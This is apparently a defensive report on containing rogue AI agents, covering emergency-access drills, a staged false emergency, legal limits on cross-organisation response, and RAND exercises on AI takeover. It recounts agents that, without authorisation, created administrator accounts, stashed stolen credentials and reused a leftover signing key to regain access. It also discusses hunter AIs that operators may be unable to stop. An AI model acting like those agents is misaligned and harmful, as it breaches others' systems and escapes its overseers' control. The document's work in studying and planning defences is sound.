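AWS recommends talking through the runbook step by step every quarter and practicing it twice a year outside live systems. For emergency access, the company should also test revocation on the live access system, using harmless test accounts, because a copy of that system may lack the forgotten jobs and accounts that make revocation difficult.

The drill below starts at 2 a.m. on a Saturday because much of the Hugging Face attack took place over a weekend. A tester uses a decoy credential, which sets off an alarm, and then uses a harmless test token on four servers. The responders have to find the token and the servers. The drill's target times are illustrative, since AWS leaves each organization to set its own.

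| Time | What should happen | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The tester uses the decoy and the token | |
| 02:05 | The alert wakes the responder on duty | 5 minutes from first use |
| 02:25 | Two approvers check separate evidence and activate read access for two hours | 20 minutes from the alert |
| 02:45 | The agent finds the token, a responder checks it, and a script suspends it | 20 minutes from activation |
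| 03:10 | A script isolates one of the four servers, then the other three | |
| 03:30 | Three approvers agree to destroy the token and wipe one test server, and a human does both | |
| 03:45 | The responders declare the emergency over, and the named person stops every agent | 1 minute to stop them all |
| 03:55 | Servers refuse every emergency token | 10 minutes from the end |
| 04:45 | An independent checker completes the checklist | 1 hour from the end |

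Even if the responders meet every target, the intruder has 45 minutes before the first containment. The intruder could take about 240 actions in that time at the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face. The company can let a detector isolate a machine during those 45 minutes or accept the delay.

Shortly before the end, the tester secretly leaves behind a copied token, a new account, a scheduled job and a running sub-agent. The independent checker has to find all four. If she misses any, she would probably miss some real leftovers too.

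Later drills should be harder. Rob T. Lee, speaking at a panel described in the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, pointed out that nobody had told the models that attacked Hugging Face to be stealthy, and he suggested rehearsing against an AI intruder that tries to stay quiet. He also warned defenders to expect to lose their AI assistance in the middle of an incident. A drill without agents should allow three or four times as long for the search, roughly the difference AI assistance made at Hugging Face. It will also show whether anyone still knows how to do the search without agents.

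### A staged false emergency

The company should also test whether approvers reject a request when there is no emergency. On another day, the tester makes the triage agent report an intruder on the billing server. A message from an invented colleague says that customer data is leaking and asks for access to every server's logs. The engineer who runs the billing server reports nothing unusual, and the separate sign-in records look normal.

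The approvers should refuse the wider access, tell the security team that somebody may have staged the alert, and restrict the triage agent. The tester records how long this takes, because the same checks will delay the response to a real emergency. If the approvers activate the access, it should open only fake logs, so that the test doesn't expose anything.

Approvers shouldn't learn in advance which requests are tests. Otherwise an intruder could describe a real request as a test and ask them to approve it. One person outside the approval group should know the schedule and be able to stop the test if a real attack begins.

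Rejecting two staged requests a year is weak evidence that approvers can spot deception. Approvers who wrongly approve 30% of deceptive requests would still reject two in a row 49% of the time. With a 10% error rate, they would have about a 5% chance of rejecting 29 in a row. The company can gather more evidence by sending each of five approvers a staged request every two months, which gives 30 results a year. Those results measure individual mistakes, so the company still needs the full exercise to find out whether the same forged evidence deceives everyone.

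### What the results show

Emergency access is too slow if responders repeatedly miss the activation target or give up and use an administrator's account. Timing each step helps locate the delay. If the responder woke up on time but the approvers took an hour, the company may need more approvers or quicker access to independent evidence. If activation was quick but containment was late, the agent's role may lack access to a log it needs, or one responder may have too many findings to check.

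Emergency access is too easy to open if approvers accept the false emergency or approve requests too quickly to have looked at the evidence. Frequent use is another sign, especially if the reasons given describe ordinary work.

Revocation has failed if any old token still works, a planted leftover remains after the checklist is complete, or nobody can explain a new permission. This is true even if the company met the one-hour target. If the checker missed a leftover, the company should find out why, correct the checklist and repeat that part of the drill within days.

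The company should repeat both the timed drill and the false emergency after any change to the approval process, because a change that improves one result may worsen the other. For example, if the company drops the phone call to the engineer, activation may take 10 minutes instead of 20, but the approvers may accept the false emergency.

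## Defending systems that belong to others

A company's managers can authorize any search or repair on its own systems, but they can't give an agent the right to access somebody else's server. If a rogue AI spreads beyond the company, the defenders depend on other organizations, which may not yet know they are dealing with the same attack.

### July 16 to 20, 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating one incident as if it were two. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Willison, working from OpenAI's August talk, dates this first contact to July 16.

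Some people at OpenAI already knew that agents had been scanning the research network, because a monitoring tool had flagged it on June 27. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Incident response leaders did not realize how significant the agents' message board was, so whoever wrote to Hugging Face in July probably had no reason to suspect OpenAI's own models.

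Another alert on July 19 pointed to unusual activity around the server that supplied the agents with software packages. At first, OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face. Early on July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account.

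Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the days from the intrusion. OpenAI says it made the connection on July 20 and told Hugging Face the same day, though the headline could suggest that it knew all along.

The delay mattered because Hugging Face could expel the intruder, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. If Hugging Face had known the server's name by July 17 and sent it in reply to OpenAI's first message, OpenAI might have shut the agents out before July 19.

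The attack also passed through systems that belonged to neither company. The agents used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users, a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and the account at the third company. No single organization had authority to search all these systems.

### What computer-misuse law requires

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one without authorization. Damage includes making a system or its data unavailable, so disconnecting a stranger's server could count as damage even if it is attacking you. The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no general exception for private defenders. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly makes it an offense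 to access a program or data when you know you aren't authorized to.

Having a working password for someone else's system does not authorize a defender to use it. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had Hugging Face credentials that might still have worked, and they could have tried to sign in to see what their agents had done. Instead, they took the lawful course and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, which also revealed the connection between the two investigations.

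*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, states that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. The US offenses described above require intent, and OpenAI says that its agents' actions were unintended. A company that sends an agent into another organization's server to remove a rogue AI does intend the access, so it could be in a weaker legal position than a company whose agent got in by accident, even though it meant to help.

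Without anyone's permission, a company can still block traffic from the compromised system, revoke credentials it issued to the system's owner, delete the intruder's files from its own platform and warn the owner. To go further, it needs the owner's consent or a government's help.

### Consent agreed in advance

In the opening example, some of the logs the responders needed were on a supplier's servers. The company's contract with the supplier could specify beforehand which logs would be available, the longest period of access, and who at each firm can confirm an emergency. The supplier would create a dormant role for the company's log-reading agent. The company's approvers would request access, but only the supplier's staff could activate the role, so a rogue AI would have to deceive people at both organizations to gain access. The drawback is that the company would have to wait for the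 supplier's on-call staff as well as its own.

Consent to emergency access covers only those who gave it. Hugging Face presumably had no agreement with the Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base. Service providers can fill part of this gap, because their terms usually let them suspend a customer's account for abuse, whether or not the customer caused it. But suspending an account is much easier to justify than letting an outside agent read its contents, and a provider that allowed such access on request would soon lose customers.

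### The FBI and the Exchange servers

A court can authorize someone else to act when a system's owner doesn't. In early 2021, hacking groups exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, an email system that organizations run on their own machines. The groups planted web shells, small programs that let someone control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the flaws on March 2, and owners removed the shells from thousands of machines. But hundreds of servers in the United States still had them at the end of March, according to the Justice Department (2021).

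A magistrate in Houston granted the FBI's request for a court order, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Agents then sent a command to each server through the intruders' own web shell. The command copied and then deleted the shell. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* notes that the FBI did not inform the owners or get their consent. After the Justice Department announced the operation on April 13, the FBI tried to notify owners by email, and asked internet providers to pass on the message when it had no address.

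The operation covered only one early group's remaining shells, and the FBI (2021) warned owners that it had not patched the flaws or looked for other malicious software. Any second back door an intruder had installed was still there, and attackers could break into unpatched servers again.

The command's narrowness also made the magistrate's approval meaningful, because the FBI could describe in advance exactly what the command would do. If the FBI had asked to send an AI agent to "find and remove the intruder," the magistrate would have known much less about what they were approving, because the agent would have decided on each server what to read and delete.

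Six weeks passed between Microsoft's announcement and the FBI's removal of the web shells, while the Hugging Face attack took four and a half days. Much of the six weeks was spent waiting for owners to clean their own servers, so the delay doesn't show how fast a court can act. Prosecutors could also draft an application in advance and arrange for a judge to be on call. But the web shells stayed in place while the lawyers worked, and a rogue AI might move or change its back doors before a judge signed the order. The FBI also limited its operation to servers in the United States, and removing an AI that had spread worldwide would require cooperation from many governments.

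### The Welchia worm

On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Infections peaked two days later. That same month, a second worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw without their owners' permission, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

Welchia deleted Blaster, but Microsoft said it didn't always install the patch. Its search for more machines also flooded networks with traffic, so administrators had to fight it like any other worm. The author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, a form of automatic expiry, but that was too late to prevent the network outages of autumn 2003.

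Welchia's author and the FBI both used the attackers' way in without the owners' consent. Welchia attempted the more ambitious repair, since a successful patch would have closed the kind of hole that the FBI left open. But the FBI had identified the servers it was going to contact, and its command couldn't spread to any others. Welchia spread wherever it could, onto machines its author had never seen, and no owner could test it first or refuse it.

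A company that uses Welchia's approach on a server that is attacking it takes a legal risk, and it knows little about what else that server does. The server may be running a hospital's appointment system, and a script that works well on the company's own machines could stop that system. Companies will still be tempted to use this approach, particularly if the server's owner doesn't respond.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

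Governments can do more than companies, but they would first have to know who they were facing. RAND, an American research organization, tested how officials might respond in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), its report on the exercise, was published that October.

Each run lasted two hours, and the participants played members of the National Security Council committee that advises the US president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide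 and had begun to take over factories. Their motives were unknown.

Attribution came first in the discussions because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should prepare to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. But participants wanted China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI.

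The design encouraged this result, since participants weren't told who the attacker was and were then asked how to respond to the uncertainty. The group was also mixed. According to the report's table, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official among 12 people. Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on who took part. A government that mistakes a rogue AI for a Chinese attack could start a war while the AI continues to spread.

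Participants also looked for actions that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Similarly, Hugging Face could expel its intruder in July without knowing whose it was.

Several of the gaps participants identified concern other people's systems. They noted that the government would have limited means to observe the AI and would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. They wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could, and they recognized that it would have to work with the companies that make and operate those systems, including some abroad. When they discussed building shutdown switches into networked products, some raised concerns about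 security and civil rights. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network that everyone would use to coordinate.

In every run, participants wanted to counterattack once they knew an AI was responsible, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

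### Sending AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), who co-wrote the report, examined such options the next month in a separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers only an AI that has spread, or probably will spread, around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He looks at measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: nuclear detonations in space to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and the use of specialized AI against the rogue AI. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center.

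Vermeer describes two kinds of specialized AI. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs. The vermin would have to break into machines, keep themselves running there, and rewrite themselves to suit new systems and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. They would take over people's computers on purpose, unlike Welchia, which slowed networks as a side effect.

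Ideally, the vermin would also contain a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it to remove the vermin. Leaving it out is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, but in any lesser emergency, doing so would leave self-modifying programs on the world's computers with no reliable way to remove them.

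"Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. It would need to break into systems, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under reliable human control. Vermeer suspects the last two may be incompatible, because an AI that must stay within limits could lose to one that has none. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but the hunter might then also be too slow or cautious to win.

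He begins by defining these tools as narrow models with little or no agency, but a hunter hardly seems to fit that definition. It would have to decide for itself what belongs to the rogue AI and what belongs to the owner on thousands of unfamiliar machines. If a person had to approve every deletion, as the earlier rules for destructive actions require, the rogue AI could probably copy itself faster than the approvals arrived.

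The best argument for hunter/killer AI is that it could use entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing capacity from scattered machines and fight to keep it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits on the hunter/killer AI, provided that more computing capacity makes an AI more capable in such a contest. The advantage would be smaller if the rogue AI had already captured a large data center.

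If the hunter were too weak, the rogue AI could delete it, and might learn its methods first. It would be worse if the rogue AI captured the hunter. Unlike the company's log-reading agent, a hunter can't have a low limit on its permissions, because its job is to enter and change other people's systems. Whoever captured it would have a program that can break in almost anywhere and is hard to remove.

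The hunter could also become a rogue AI without anyone capturing it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A hunter skilled enough to evade and outlast a rogue AI might be just as hard for its operators to stop.

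Vermeer concludes that none of the options he examined is likely to be reliable. He considers specialized AI more promising than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. He therefore puts more weight on preventing the crisis and on planning with partners beforehand, so that many organizations can respond locally and together.

### What organizations could agree on now

| Arrangement | Harm if a rogue AI captures or misuses it | Agree on it now? |
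|---|---|---|
| Contacts for revoking stolen credentials | Locks out some users until somebody checks | Yes |
| Exchange of clues, such as server and account names | Reveals what the defenders know, or misleads them | Yes |
| Time-limited access to read one customer's logs | Leaks that customer's data | Yes, if the supplier switches it on |
| Requests to isolate a machine or suspend an account | Disconnects one customer | Yes, if the provider decides and acts |
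| Write access to many organizations' systems | Changes or destroys all of them | No |
| Defensive AI that spreads by itself | Damage without a clear limit | No |

As a matter of judgment, it is better for a system's owner to take defensive action than for an outsider to do so. If OpenAI reports a stolen Hugging Face credential and Hugging Face suspends it, OpenAI does not need access to Hugging Face's systems. Each company would name people whom the others can reach at any hour, agree with the other companies on a separate channel for verifying callers, and keep the contact list offline.

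The sender of a report could also prove that they have seen the stolen credential by submitting a fingerprint of it, which the issuer would compare with its own records. If the credential is long and random, nobody can guess its fingerprint without having seen it. A rogue AI could lock out owners by reporting credentials it had stolen, but it would lose the access those credentials gave it. Issuers could therefore suspend ordinary users' credentials automatically. They could call before suspending an administrator's, because a rogue AI might accept that loss to lock out administrators during an attack.

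Exchanging clues is just as simple, and in July it might have helped more. Sharing the clues that finally connected the two investigations didn't require either company to open its systems to the other. Companies may hesitate to share clues because doing so can look like an admission of fault. An agreement could state that it isn't one, and could limit the recipients to named responders, because an intruder who reads the clues learns which of its hiding places haven't been found.

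Read access is harder to agree on because a leak can't be undone. It seems acceptable when a supplier opens only the requesting customer's records and masks any secrets and other customers' data. An agent with standing access to the logs of every member of an industry group would sooner find intruders active in several members' systems, but it would also gather information about every member's weaknesses in one place.

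Pooling emergency access is dangerous because every company can lose control of it at once. Suppose 200 companies each face a 1% chance a year that a rogue AI captures their emergency access. If each company keeps its own access and the captures are independent, an average of two companies lose control each year, and it is practically impossible for 20 or more to do so in the same year. If all 200 entrust their access to one shared defending agent with the same 1% risk, the average is still two a year, but all 200 lose control together in an average of one year in a hundred, and none of them can then help the others.

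The risk probably wouldn't stay at 1%, because an attacker would gain 200 times as much from the shared agent and could justify far more effort to capture it. But a shared defender could afford better security than most of its members. If that reduced the risk to 0.1%, the average would fall to one company every five years. The lower average makes sharing attractive for permissions that can do only limited harm, such as receiving reports of stolen credentials, but it is a poor reason to share write access, because companies can recover much more easily from scattered failures than from a simultaneous one.

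Security vendors already have wide access to many customers' machines, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Those customers at least know what the vendor's software normally does. Giving an AI agent control of that access would add a decision-maker that could itself go rogue.

These agreements don't cover owners who never answer, and the Exchange case suggests that a large attack would leave hundreds of them. Governments could draft applications for narrow removal orders in advance and agree with other countries to act on the same day. But a rogue AI that moves within hours would often have left a machine before the order arrived. In the meantime, other companies can refuse all connections from that machine without anyone's consent.
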